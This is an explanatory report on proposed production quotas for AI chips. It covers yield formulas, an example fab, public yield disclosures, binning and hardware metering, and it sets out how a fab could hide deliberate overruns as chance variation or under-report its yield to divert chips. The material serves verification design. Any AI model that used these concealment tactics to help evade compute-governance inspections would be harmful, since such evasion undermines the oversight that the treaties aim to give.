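# Yield variation as cover for small overruns of AI chip production quotas

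## Production quotas for AI chips and why output is uncertain

A production quota for AI chips limits how many chips, or how much total computing power, a factory may produce in a given period. Researchers who want governments to be able to slow or stop the development of advanced AI have proposed such quotas because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of factories can make. A chip factory, or fab, does not fully control its output. It decides how many silicon discs to process, but learns only weeks or months later how many of the chips on them work. A fab can therefore exceed its quota by accident, so one that means to cheat can make a few per cent extra and claim the excess was accidental. No such quota is in force. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed AI chips and export controls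 among the disputes still open after Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The new American rule described in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) restricts where firms may sell AI chips, not how many a fab may make.

### From wafer to accelerator

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Machines lay thin films on it, print patterns with light and etch away part of the material, repeating the cycle through hundreds of steps until the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. A saw then cuts the circuits apart, and each one is called a die. AI chips have large dies. The die in Nvidia's H100, which much of this literature uses as a standard unit, covers 814 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about sixty of them.

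Not all sixty dies will work. A speck of dust or a flaw in a single layer can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to have such a defect. The yield is the share of dies that pass their tests. Machine settings also affect it. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) notes that one line in a process recipe (the list of settings for a machine) can determine whether a wafer yields or is scrapped. A bad setting affects every die on the wafer, and perhaps many wafers before anyone notices. The next section looks at factory data on how much yields vary in practice.

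Fabs can save some failed material through rework. If a light-sensitive coating goes on badly or a pattern prints out of line, the fab can strip the coating and print again, as long as it catches the problem before etching.

When the last layer is done, probes test each die. A die counts as good if it passes for the product it will be sold as. Manufacturers also sort working dies into grades by speed, power use or number of working cores, which is called binning. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die switched on, so a die with a few dead blocks still passes. A die with more dead blocks may go into a cheaper product. The pass mark is therefore partly a commercial choice, and the same wafer can have a higher or lower yield depending on what the manufacturer wants to sell.

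Good dies go on to packaging, where a machine mounts one or more of them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a common base to make an accelerator, the finished AI chip. Packaging has its own yield, and failures are costly because a bad joint can waste a good die and the memory next to it.

### The proposals for a limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate the monitoring of memory and logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and any plant it could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Under paragraph 7, the coalition's Executive Council, at first just the two leading powers, could limit total annual production. The limit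 is meant to let owners replace ageing chips and expand a little, while keeping any country from building a stockpile that would help it reach superintelligence sooner if it left the treaty. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes more elaborate production controls. Governments would divide quotas among their manufacturers under an international agreement, modelled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled drugs and on OPEC, the oil producers' group. A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above a set level. It would log every batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger, which regulators would check against factory output and shipping data. Penalties for exceeding a quota or falsifying data would include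 fines, loss of the licence and a blacklist that cuts the firm off from equipment and design software.

Neither Article VI nor these production controls set a tolerance band, meaning an amount by which a fab can exceed its quota without penalty. Read literally, the scheme of Al Ramiah and colleagues could have a fab fined for making one chip over its quota. Both groups may simply have been sketching a regime and left the details for later. There are few other sources to consult. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found production caps in only these two. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions fab inspections to check that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips, but does not explain how an inspector would determine the number.

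Production quotas are practical only because so few plants make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and think that only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. They add that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this concentration as worth preserving because inspectors would have fewer sites to watch.

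### Where to count

An agreement could attach the quota to any of four quantities, and each leaves something open.

| Counting point | What an inspector can establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | How many discs enter the line | How many working chips they will give |
| Good dies | How many pass the fab's own tests | Whether the rejects really failed, and where the fab put the pass mark |
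| Packaged accelerators | The exact number of finished units | Whether good dies left before the declared packaging line |
| Total computing power | The sum of the units' rated performance | Whether the ratings match what the silicon can do |

A fab cannot exceed a limit on wafer starts by accident, because it chooses how many wafers to start. But the limit controls computing power only loosely. Yields usually rise as engineers learn a process, so the same allowance of wafers would give more chips each year. Enforcing the limit would also require telling wafers of AI dies apart from wafers of phone chips made in the same building.

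A limit on packaged accelerators, by contrast, is exact, and an honest fab can respect it by closing the packaging line on the day it reaches the quota. If yields were good, the fab is left with surplus dies, which cost it money and are also the sort of stockpile that paragraph 7 is meant to prevent, because they are one packaging step away from use. Accidental overruns therefore still occur, but as unpackaged dies, and someone has to decide whether those count toward the quota.

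Computing power is the quota unit closest to what the proposals are meant to limit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Scher and colleagues define as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a "total processing performance" of 15,840 on the scale that US export rules use. Binning directly affects this measure, because two dies from the same wafer can add different amounts to the total depending on the grade the manufacturer assigns.

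Under Article V of the treaty draft, a broken or defective AI chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction. The draft leaves open whether a die that fails its first test on the wafer is already an "AI chip". If it is, every die on the wafer counts against the quota, working or not, and the fab can't exceed its limit through unexpectedly high yield. Scrap would use up quota until its destruction was certified, which would give the fab a strong reason to have it destroyed promptly in front of witnesses.

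### Variation, miscounting and ignorance

Calling everything that makes a fab's output hard to judge "noise" conflates three problems that need different remedies: real variation in output, counting errors, and the inspector's ignorance of the true yield.

Yield variation changes how many chips a fab actually produces. A hypothetical fab with a quota of 100,000 accelerators a year, 60 dies per wafer and an expected yield of 60 per cent would plan on 36 good dies per wafer and start 2,778 wafers. If the yield turned out to be 63 per cent, those wafers would produce about 105,000 good dies (ignoring packaging losses), putting the fab 5 per cent over its quota without having done anything wrong. Perfect measurement would not remove the excess, because the extra chips exist.

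Counting error is a fact about the measurement, and here chips differ from most of the materials that arms inspectors worry about. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the bookkeeping rule for nuclear material:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock at the end. MUF, "material unaccounted for", is the difference between the stock on record and the stock present. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, inspectors expect some difference even if everyone is honest, because scales and flow meters are imprecise and processing leaves residues. If the material comes as separate items, the difference should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake, that someone should look into.

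Finished accelerators can be counted one by one, so there is no measurement error to allow for. If a warehouse starts the month with 1,000, receives 5,000 and ships 4,800, it should have 1,200 left. If it has 1,199, either a chip is missing or a clerk has made a mistake. Serial numbers make the check stronger. A registry could use a unique identifier to track each advanced AI chip from fabrication to destruction, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as feasible in the near term. Counting error is therefore a poor excuse for a chipmaker, at least for chips that are presented for counting.

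An inspector who doesn't know the true yield can miss chips that nobody presents. Suppose that the hypothetical fab has its lucky year but reports a yield of 60 per cent. The inspector counts 2,778 wafers in and 100,000 accelerators out. Both counts are correct and fit the reported yield, but the fab has recorded 5,000 good dies as scrap and diverted them. Recounting the accelerators would not help, but independent knowledge of the yield, for instance from test logs or samples of the declared scrap, would.

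A dishonest fab can thus exploit either real variation in yield or the inspector's ignorance of its true output. If it openly overproduces by starting more wafers than it needs, it can blame the surplus on variation. The surplus is recorded, so the only dispute is over intent. If it hides the surplus, inspectors see no overrun to dispute. Hiding is harder, since the dies still need memory and packaging, but it gives the fab chips that no one is monitoring.

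### Why small overruns matter

An overrun of 5,000 H100s, even if it is only 5 per cent of a quota, is large by the standards of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft would require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared and monitored facility. They chose this threshold partly by estimating how long an unmonitored cluster would need to do something forbidden. Sixteen H100s, working in 8-bit numbers and busy half the time, would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which a training run would need approval. They would take about two years to reach 10²⁴, above which the treaty would ban the run outright. On the same assumptions, 5,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in a little over two days. Real clusters of that size lose some efficiency and would take longer, but not by enough to matter.

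Finding such a cluster afterwards would be hard. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could mostly still detect a site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws some 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but that detection gets much harder below this scale. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100, everything fits in a shipping container. They caution that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better than open research, and that deliberate concealment weakens detection even for larger sites. The invented fab's surplus from one lucky year is half the 10,000 figure.

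Splitting the chips among several sites may not hinder a cheater much. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that groups of, say, 5,000 chips at different sites could carry out a large training run together. They give this as one reason to track chips from the fab onward instead of searching for secret data centres.

An overrun seems far less alarming if the surplus accelerators are registered and sent to monitored data centres than if the same number are hidden. Registered chips add a little to the world's stock of computing power and have few other effects. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if all new chips reach monitored sites, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement starts. If a fab leaks even a few thousand chips a year, inspectors have to keep searching.

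Shaving is the deliberate, repeated production of overruns small enough to pass as chance. If the hypothetical fab overran its quota by 2 per cent each year, it would accumulate 2,000 extra accelerators annually and 10,000 in five years, although the first would be getting old by then, since AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years.

A rule for catching deliberate overruns can produce a false accusation against a fab that did not cheat, or it can miss a real overrun. With the numbers above, a rule that treats any excess over 2 per cent as cheating would flag the honest fab in its lucky year. Raising the threshold to 10 per cent would avoid that, but it would also let a dishonest fab take almost 10,000 accelerators every year without setting off an alarm.

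## Factory data on how much good-chip output varies

To judge whether an excess of 2 per cent or 10 per cent is suspicious, an inspector needs to know how much an honest fab's output normally varies. Chipmakers guard this information, so outsiders have to estimate it from the formulas engineers use to predict yield, a few company statements, and a larger number of press reports, some of which contradict each other.

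### Yield formulas and clustered flaws

The basic formula needs two numbers: the area of the die, A, and the defect density, D0, which is the average number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre of wafer. Their product is the average number of such flaws per die. If flaws land at random and independently of one another, the count on each die follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of dies with no flaw at all is

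Y = e^(−D0·A)

An 8 cm² die, about the size of the H100's, has an average of 0.8 fatal defects on a process with D0 = 0.10, so the formula gives a yield of 44.9 per cent.

Real large chips yield better than this. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan, recounts that the engineer B. T. Murphy noticed the discrepancy as early as 1964 and that later work traced it to clustering. A scratch, particles from a dirty chamber or an uneven film near the wafer's edge can put many flaws in one area and few elsewhere. One flaw is enough to make a die fail, so further flaws on the same die do no extra harm. Suppose half of a wafer has 0.4 flaws per die and the other half has 1.2. The average is still 0.8, but the two halves yield 67 and 30 per cent, which makes 48.6 per cent overall instead of 44.9.

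Murphy kept the Poisson formula and let the flaw density itself vary from place to place. He assumed a triangular spread, in which densities near the average are the most common and none exceeds twice the average:

Y = ((1 − e^(−D0·A)) / (D0·A))²

For the 8 cm² die this gives 47.4 per cent. Later researchers replaced the triangle with a gamma distribution, a more flexible curve that fits factory data better. The result is the negative binomial formula:

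Y = (1 + D0·A/c)^(−c)

The cluster parameter c is small when flaws bunch strongly. With c = 2, the yield is 51.0 per cent. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for processors built from several dies, uses this form and describes it as one of the two most widely used.

Choosing c takes some judgement. Bogdanov and colleagues give typical values of about 0.3 to 7 and note that clustering effectively disappears above 4 or 5. At D0 = 0.10, raising c from 0.3 to 7 lowers the yield of the 8 cm² die from 68 to 47 per cent. Calculating a defect density from a yield also requires choosing a formula first. A 45 per cent yield on this die implies a D0 of 0.100 by the Poisson formula, 0.108 by Murphy's and 0.123 by the negative binomial with c = 2.

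Clustering also affects how much output varies, which matters more for a quota than the average does. Bogdanov and colleagues treat it as a hierarchy: flaws differ between areas of a wafer, between wafers in a lot (a batch that travels through the fab together) and between lots. For a chip with n components, each with an average chance p of being faulty, they derive the variance of the number of flaws per chip as

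σ² = np(1 + g₁n + g₂n + g₃n + …)

Each g measures the clustering at one level of the hierarchy. With every g at zero, the variance equals the average, as in a Poisson distribution. Each level of clustering adds separately to the variance, so an engineer with enough production data can estimate how much of the variation comes from wafers and how much from lots. In the worked example, with half a flaw per chip on average, one level of clustering raises the share of flawless chips from 61 to 71 per cent, and a second level raises it to 77. Badly damaged chips also become more common, and the number with exactly five flaws rises from 2 to 88 in 10,000. A fab with strongly clustered flaws therefore has a higher average yield and less uniform wafers.

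### Why large dies magnify small changes

Suppose engineers clean up one process step and D0 falls from 0.10 to 0.09. On a 1 cm² die, the Poisson yield rises from 90.5 to 91.4 per cent, so the same wafers give 1 per cent more chips. On an 8 cm² die, it rises from 44.9 to 48.7 per cent, which gives 8.3 per cent more chips. As a rule of thumb, a 1 per cent change in D0 changes output by D0·A per cent, which is 0.8 per cent for the large die and 0.1 per cent for the small one.

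The same improvement raises output less when defects cluster, by 7.2 per cent under Murphy's formula and by 6.0 per cent under the negative binomial with c = 2.

| D0 (flaws per cm²) | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 48.7% | 50.8% | 54.1% |
| 0.10 | 44.9% | 47.4% | 51.0% |
| 0.20 | 20.2% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| 0.50 | 1.8% | 6.0% | 11.1% |

*Yield of an 8 cm² die, calculated from the three formulas.*

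Mature processes typically have a defect density between 0.1 and 0.2 defects per cm², according to TechSpot, a technology news site. Differences within that range have relatively little effect on the output of good phone chips, but a fab making 8 cm² dies would get more than twice as many good ones at 0.1 as at 0.2 by the Poisson formula, or 65 per cent more by the negative binomial. An inspector who knew only that a process was mature would therefore know very little about how many AI chips to expect from it.

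### An example fab

The sources of variation can be compared using a hypothetical fab whose inputs are all assumed. Its quota is 1,000,000 accelerators a year, each with one 8 cm² die. Each wafer holds 62 dies, the defect density (D0) is 0.10 per cm², yield follows the Poisson formula, and no dies are lost in packaging. The expected output is then 27.9 good dies per wafer, so the fab needs about 36,000 wafers a year, processed in 1,440 lots of 25.

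Production on this scale is realistic. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that switching a quarter of the current smartphone-chip wafer starts on TSMC's 3-nanometre process to Nvidia's Rubin accelerators would make about 700,000 of them. Each Rubin uses two large dies, so that is about 1.4 million dies from part of one process at one company.

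The fab makes about 2.23 million dies, each with a 44.9 per cent chance of passing. If each die passed or failed independently, and this were the only source of variation, the standard deviation of the number of good dies would be the square root of 2,230,000 × 0.449 × 0.551, or about 740. That is 0.07 per cent of a million accelerators, so an honest fab would almost never exceed its quota by even 0.3 per cent.

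Differences between lots add more variation. Each lot passes through particular machines in a particular week, and some come out better than others. If lot yields have a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the average, good and bad lots largely cancel over the year's 1,440 lots. The year's output then varies by 10 per cent divided by the square root of 1,440, which is 0.26 per cent, or about 2,600 accelerators. If single wafers also differed by 20 per cent, independently of their lots, that would contribute another 0.11 per cent.

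The 10 per cent figure may be wrong, but the effect of any error is limited. In the most extreme case, every lot is either perfect or worthless, and 45 per cent are perfect. No real fab comes near that, and even then the year's output would vary by only 2.9 per cent.

Variation that affects every lot, called shared variation, does not average out across lots. If D0 stays at 0.09 instead of 0.10 for the whole year, because the machines run cleaner or an engineer found a better setting, the fab makes 83,000 more accelerators than it planned. Even a drop from 0.1000 to 0.0997, far too small for anyone outside the fab to notice, adds as much output as one standard deviation of the random lot-to-lot variation.

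| Source of variation | Assumed size | Effect on the year's output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent die failures | 45% of dies pass | ±0.07% (about 740 accelerators) |
| Independent differences between wafers | ±20% | ±0.11% (about 1,050) |
| Independent differences between lots | ±10% | ±0.26% (about 2,600) |
| D0 that differs from month to month | ±10%, months independent | ±2.3% (about 23,000) |
| D0 lower all year | 10% lower | +8.3% (about 83,000) |

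*Calculated for the example fab. All sizes are assumptions.*

Making more chips does not reduce the variation that lots share. In a fab twice as large, lot-to-lot variation would fall from 0.26 to 0.19 per cent of output, but a 10 per cent drop in D0 would still raise output by 8.3 per cent.

An attentive fab can correct some of the excess. If yields improve in March, it can start fewer wafers for the rest of the year. A late improvement is harder to correct because the wafers already in the line will finish anyway. If a wafer takes three months from start to test (another assumption) and a fall in D0 to 0.09 first appears in October's finished wafers, the fab will make about 21,000 more accelerators than expected that quarter, or 2.1 per cent of the quota. It could avoid the overrun by holding back unfinished wafers, but that would cost money and create a stock of half-made chips. So if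 an honest fab monitors its yields and adjusts production, its unavoidable overrun is probably much smaller than the swing in its yield.

Everything then turns on how large the shared swings in real fabs are, and how well a fab can forecast them.

### What chipmakers disclose about defects and learning

TSMC publishes the shape of its defect curves but not the scale. At a 2025 symposium, it compared the defect density of N2, its 2-nanometre process, with that of three earlier generations at the same stage of development. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (2025) describes a chart that runs from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. Density fell steeply on every process, but the 5-nanometre family improved fastest early on and the 7-nanometre family more gradually. TSMC attributes faster learning to higher volumes and a greater variety of products,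 since both expose flaws sooner. A regulator who forecast the yield of one process from the history of the last could therefore be far off, and the size of the error would depend partly on demand for chips.

The company's later statements are similar. An executive said in 2026 that N2's yield was ahead of where the 3-nanometre process had been at the same point, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS (2026). In a symposium release, TSMC (2026) refers to the "strong yield performance" of its 2-nanometre platform, and its account of 2025 reports "excellent progress" in N2's yield. Neither statement gives a figure. The account of 2025 also says that TSMC had registered 656,387 trade secrets internally since 2013.

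In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, put the yield of a 256-megabit memory test chip on the future A14 process at close to 90 per cent. Three months earlier the company had reported more than 80 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. The same kind of test chip on N2 took a year to go from over 50 to over 80 per cent. These chips are small, repetitive structures that engineers use to monitor a process, and Tom's Hardware cautions that their yield does not represent that of a commercial processor. They do show how quickly a process can improve. A rise of roughly ten points in three months affects all lots and would far exceed random variation between them. However, A14 is still about two years from volume production, and a fab under a quota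 would more likely be running an older process.

Intel has been more open, partly because investors were worried. Its 18A process, roughly a competitor to N2, had low and erratic yields when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in 2025. The finance chief, David Zinsner, told an investor conference in 2026 that some wafers were "yielding a lot less and some are yielding a lot more", and that Tan was working to reduce the difference. He gave no figure for the spread. Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO embraces its 18A node for external customers* (2026) adds that this volatility makes supply hard to plan. Intel struggled to forecast well even with full access to its own data and a strong incentive to do so.

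The research firm BlueFin later told clients that Intel had fixed the wafer-to-wafer problem. Intel has not said this itself, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* warns against reading much into the note. Consistent wafers do not imply a low defect density. Some dies have no flaws but still miss their speed or power limits, and others pass every test and then fail burn-in, a stress run that weeds out weak chips. TechSpot reports that BlueFin also thinks 18A has probably reached the lower end of the 0.1 to 0.2 range. Intel's own claim is about the rate of improvement.

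That rate, 7 per cent a month, is the most useful public number on yield learning. John Pitzer, an Intel vice-president, gave it at an investor conference in November 2025, according to TrendForce's *Intel’s Two-Front Push* (2025). Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* quotes him calling 7 per cent the industry average for a new process in its ramp, the period when a fab is raising output and still finding flaws. The figure is a company's description of its industry, made to reassure shareholders, and Pitzer did not explain how Intel measures it.

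If the 7 per cent is relative, so that each month's wafers give 1.07 times as many good dies as the month before, yield more than doubles in a year. A fab that began at 15 per cent in January would reach about 32 per cent in December. If it started the same number of wafers every month on the assumption that January's yield would last, it would make 49 per cent more chips than planned. A competent fab would build the expected learning into its plan, so its output would miss the plan only by the error in that forecast. If learning ran at 8 per cent a month instead of the expected 7, the year's output would be 6 per cent high, and at 6 per cent a month it would be nearly 6 per cent low. An error of one percentage point in the learning rate therefore changes the year's output by more than twenty times the 0.26 per cent from lots.

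Such learning cannot go on for long. At that rate, the example fab's yield would rise from 45 per cent to more than 100 per cent within a year, which is impossible. Yields level off late in a process's life and become easier to forecast. A fab on a four-year-old process therefore has a much weaker excuse for a 6 per cent overrun than one in its first year, and a tolerance band that ignored the age of the process would be too strict for new processes or too lax for old ones.

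Press figures for the newest processes are rougher still. Digital Citizen's *Intel 14A Defect Density Progress Could Point to an Earlier 2028 Launch* says that Intel's 14A, the successor to 18A, had a defect density of 0.5 in June 2026 and a target of 0.1 to 0.2 by early 2027. It treats the 0.5 as reported, not official. If that figure is right and Intel meets the target, the yield of an 8 cm² die would rise within a year by a factor of 11 to 25 under the Poisson formula, or about 3 to 5 under the negative binomial with c = 2. Earlier press reports put the yield of an 18A laptop processor at 5 to 10 per cent. Zinsner disputed them, according to the news aggregator Particle News, but gave no figure that would settle the matter.

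The evidence is thinnest for lot-to-lot spread. Bogdanov and colleagues give the mathematics for separating wafer effects from lot effects but no measurements, and Intel's remarks are about wafers. The 10 per cent in the example is a guess at a plausible order of magnitude. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, because independent lots average out, and even a 30 per cent spread between them would contribute only about 0.8 per cent to the spread in total output.

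### Memory stacks and packaging

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies. Any of the dies can fail, and so can the stacking. HBM yields have changed at least as fast as logic chip yields.

Samsung's HBM4, the memory generation used in the newest accelerators, had a yield below 60 per cent when mass production began in February 2026 and reached 80 per cent by August, according to an industry source cited by the newspaper Seoul Economic Daily and relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). The same source said that Samsung had not expected to reach 80 per cent until the end of the year. If the account is right, Samsung reached that yield about four months early, and its lines were producing a third more stacks from the same material than in February. Samsung's next version, HBM4E, had already passed 70 per cent in internal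 reliability tests by July, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race*.

These reports do not fit together well. In August, TrendForce cited an outlet that put the yield of Samsung's underlying memory dies above 80 per cent early in the year. In April, TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) had relayed an estimate from another outlet, Chosun Biz, that the yield of dies meant for HBM4 was still below 60 per cent. The two figures may measure different things, since one could cover all memory dies made on the process and the other only those fit for stacking. Reports on SK hynix, Samsung's main rival, also conflict. In August, industry insiders put its HBM4 yield in the 80 per cent range, but in November Chosun Biz said only that it had passed 70 per cent, as relayed in 杨's *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (2026).

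SK hynix itself says little about its yields. Song and Choi (2026), in *HBM4 Yield and Quality Stable… HBM4E Mass Production in 2027*, reported that the company described its HBM4 yields as stable on its July earnings call but gave no number. In October, 杨 notes, it told investors that yield had beaten its original plan and that it had raised its internal targets. In May 2024, an executive told the Financial Times that the yield of the previous generation, HBM3E, had nearly reached the company's 80 per cent target. The Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, in *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"*, noted that the company had never disclosed the number before and called process yields core confidential information.

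Memory yields matter to an accelerator quota because memory is scarce. When it is the bottleneck, a fab may have good logic dies waiting for memory stacks, and a jump in a memory supplier's yield lets the packaging line run faster with no change in the logic fab. The memory supplier is a different company, often in a different country, so no one could foresee the increase from the logic fab's own yield records.

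Packaging yields are steadier. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Package size is measured in reticles, one reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure, about 8.6 cm². In May 2026 a TSMC vice-president said that yields of the 5.5-reticle version exceeded 98 per cent (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). In August another executive said that yields were consistently above 98 per cent across several customers' AI products and as high as 99 per cent in some cases. The headline of TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) is slightly stronger.

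TSMC gave these figures at industry events where it was selling its services, so the true average could be worse. They are still more reliable than the press figures for rivals, such as the 90 per cent that Chang and Chao cite for EMIB-T, a competing Intel method.

If the example fab sends a million good dies to packaging, a rise in packaging yield from 98 to 99 per cent gives it 10,000 more accelerators, nearly four times the standard deviation from lot-to-lot variation. Packaging yield applies to the whole year's output, so its variation is also shared.

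For an ordinary processor with a single die, *Chiplet Actuary* gives the overall yield as a product of four:

Y(overall) = Y(wafer) × Y(die) × Y(packaging) × Y(test)

Y(wafer) is the share of wafers that survive the line, and Y(test) is the share of packaged chips that pass the final test. Small shared improvements compound, so if D0 in the example fab falls to 0.09 and each of the other three yields improves by 1 per cent, output rises by 11.6 per cent.

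### Binning, salvage and retesting

The formulas so far treat a die with any flaw as dead, but no maker of large AI chips would throw out every flawed die. Nvidia's Rubin, on sale since the second half of 2026, shows how much changes after the wafer is finished. Lockwood, a researcher who keeps notes on supercomputer hardware, and WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* both describe it as two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print, joined with 288 gigabytes of HBM4. The finished product has up to 224 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do most of the computing, or 112 per die.

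Designers of such chips normally include spare blocks, as Nvidia did with the H100. This example assumes that a Rubin-like die has 120 blocks, eight of them spare, that the blocks fill 60 per cent of its area, and that a flaw anywhere else makes the die unusable. With an area of 8 cm² and D0 = 0.10, as before, 44.9 per cent of dies would have no flaws. Accepting dies with up to one dead block would raise the yield to 66.5 per cent, up to two to 71.7 per cent, and up to eight to 72.6 per cent.

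The same wafers give 62 per cent more saleable dies at the loosest pass mark than at the strictest, without any change in manufacturing. Almost all of the gain comes from the first two spares, because few dies have more than two flaws in their blocks. Salvage also makes output less sensitive to defects. With all eight spares in use, a fall in defect density (D0) from 0.10 to 0.09 adds only 3.3 per cent to output, compared with 8.3 per cent when any flaw makes a die unsaleable. The 8 per cent figure is therefore an upper estimate for a real AI chip with generous spares, and an inspector would need to know the chip's design to work out how much lower the true figure is.

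A die may work completely and still be rejected because it draws too much power at the rated speed. If 5 per cent of otherwise good dies fail for this reason, a fab that sells a million accelerators a year also makes about 52,600 such rejects. If its customer decides in June to launch a slower, cheaper model, the rejects made from then on count towards that year's output, as do any the fab kept from earlier years. The number of finished accelerators counted under a quota would then jump without any change in the fab's yield or wafer starts.

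The apparent size of the surge depends on whether the quota counts accelerators or computing power. If the cheaper model used 100 blocks per die instead of 112 at the same clock speed, each one would count as a full accelerator under the first kind of quota and as about 0.89 of the full model under the second. A limit on computing power would be harder to exceed by selling weaker chips, but inspectors would have to check the grade of every product.

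Rubin pairs two dies, which complicates the count further. A million good dies make at most half a million accelerators, and each packaging failure wastes two good dies and the memory. *Chiplet Actuary* notes that simply multiplying four yields together no longer works for chips of this kind because their manufacturing flow is more complex. If the maker assembled untested dies with a yield of 72.6 per cent, only 53 per cent of pairs would have two good dies, so it has a strong reason to test every die first.

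Rework and retesting also change the number of good dies. Rework saves wafers before dicing. If 2 per cent of wafers would otherwise be scrapped and a better repair procedure saves half of them, output rises by about 1 per cent. Retesting can recover dies that failed the first test. A probe that makes poor contact can fail a good die, and a die close to a limit may pass on a second attempt or at a slightly different temperature. The example fab rejects about 1.23 million dies a year if every flaw is fatal. If a second test recovered 2 per cent of them, the fab would gain 24,500 good dies, or 2.5 per cent of its quota. Both recovery rates are assumptions, and neither requires a physical change in the process.

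Decisions like these usually apply to a whole product from the day someone changes the test program, so their effects do not average out over lots. Unlike a gradual fall in defect density, they leave a dated record, so an inspector can examine them more easily, at least if the fab has not falsified its test results. A fab that changes its pass mark in November, after filling its quota, could have waited until January.

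## Engineering studies of under-reported yield and of chip-by-chip counting

Most companies that design chips own no fab and send the layout to a contract manufacturer. They pay for the masks (the stencils that carry the pattern onto the wafer) and get back chips along with a yield figure they cannot check. In *Hardware Metering*, a survey of defences against overproduction, Koushanfar calls the relationship asymmetric because the fab sees the whole design, while the designer cannot see how many wafers the fab ran. Since the masks are already on site, extra chips cost the fab little beyond silicon and machine time.

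Suppose a designer orders 900 working chips. The fab makes 1,500 dies, of which 70 per cent work, but reports a yield of 60 per cent. It delivers the 900 and sells the other 150 working chips on its own account. Tehranipoor (2018), in the lecture slides *Hardware Metering*, attributes the problem to the foundry determining the yield figure itself.

A fab could also under-report its yield to a quota inspector, as the hypothetical fab with a quota of 100,000 did when it hid 5,000 good dies. In the engineering literature, the designer is the victim and has a strong reason to watch the fab. Under a quota, the designer might welcome the surplus, and so might the fab's host government. An inspectorate would then have to take over any protection that depends on the designer watching the fab.

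There is little public evidence that fabs misreport yields. In February 2022, South Korean media reported that Samsung was examining whether executives in its contract-manufacturing business had fabricated yield data for its 5- and 4-nanometre processes, and where money meant for improving yields had gone. Farooqui (2022), in *Fraud at Samsung's chip division under investigation after huge order loss*, relayed the report and Samsung's reply that it carried out such management reviews regularly and could share no details. TechPowerUp's *Samsung Employees Being Investigated for "Fabricating" Yields* (2022) also lists the 3-nanometre process, while the headline of PhoneArena's *Samsung execs accused of doctoring 5nm chip yield results* mentions stolen funds.

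In March, Samsung's chip chief told shareholders that the company was raising yield and reducing wafer losses, according to The Korea Times (2022). In April, an executive said that the 5-nanometre process had reached a mature yield and that the 4-nanometre process, after a slow start, was back on its expected curve, according to Park and Kim in *Samsung Electronics "Foundry Yield Stabilization... Confident in Memory Superiority"*. Samsung was conducting some kind of review, which it described as routine, but these reports don't establish that anyone falsified a number. The executives allegedly overstated yields, whereas a quota cheat would understate them. If they did, they misled a head office that owned the fab and all its records, which would suggest that an outside inspector could be misled too.

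### An identity for every chip

Hardware metering covers methods that let someone outside the fab track individual chips after manufacture. Passive metering only gives each chip an identity. The simplest identity is a serial number, engraved on the package or stored in the chip's memory. Koushanfar points out that this fails against the fab, which can give two chips the same number. Tehranipoor adds that an investigator is unlikely to find both copies among millions of chips.

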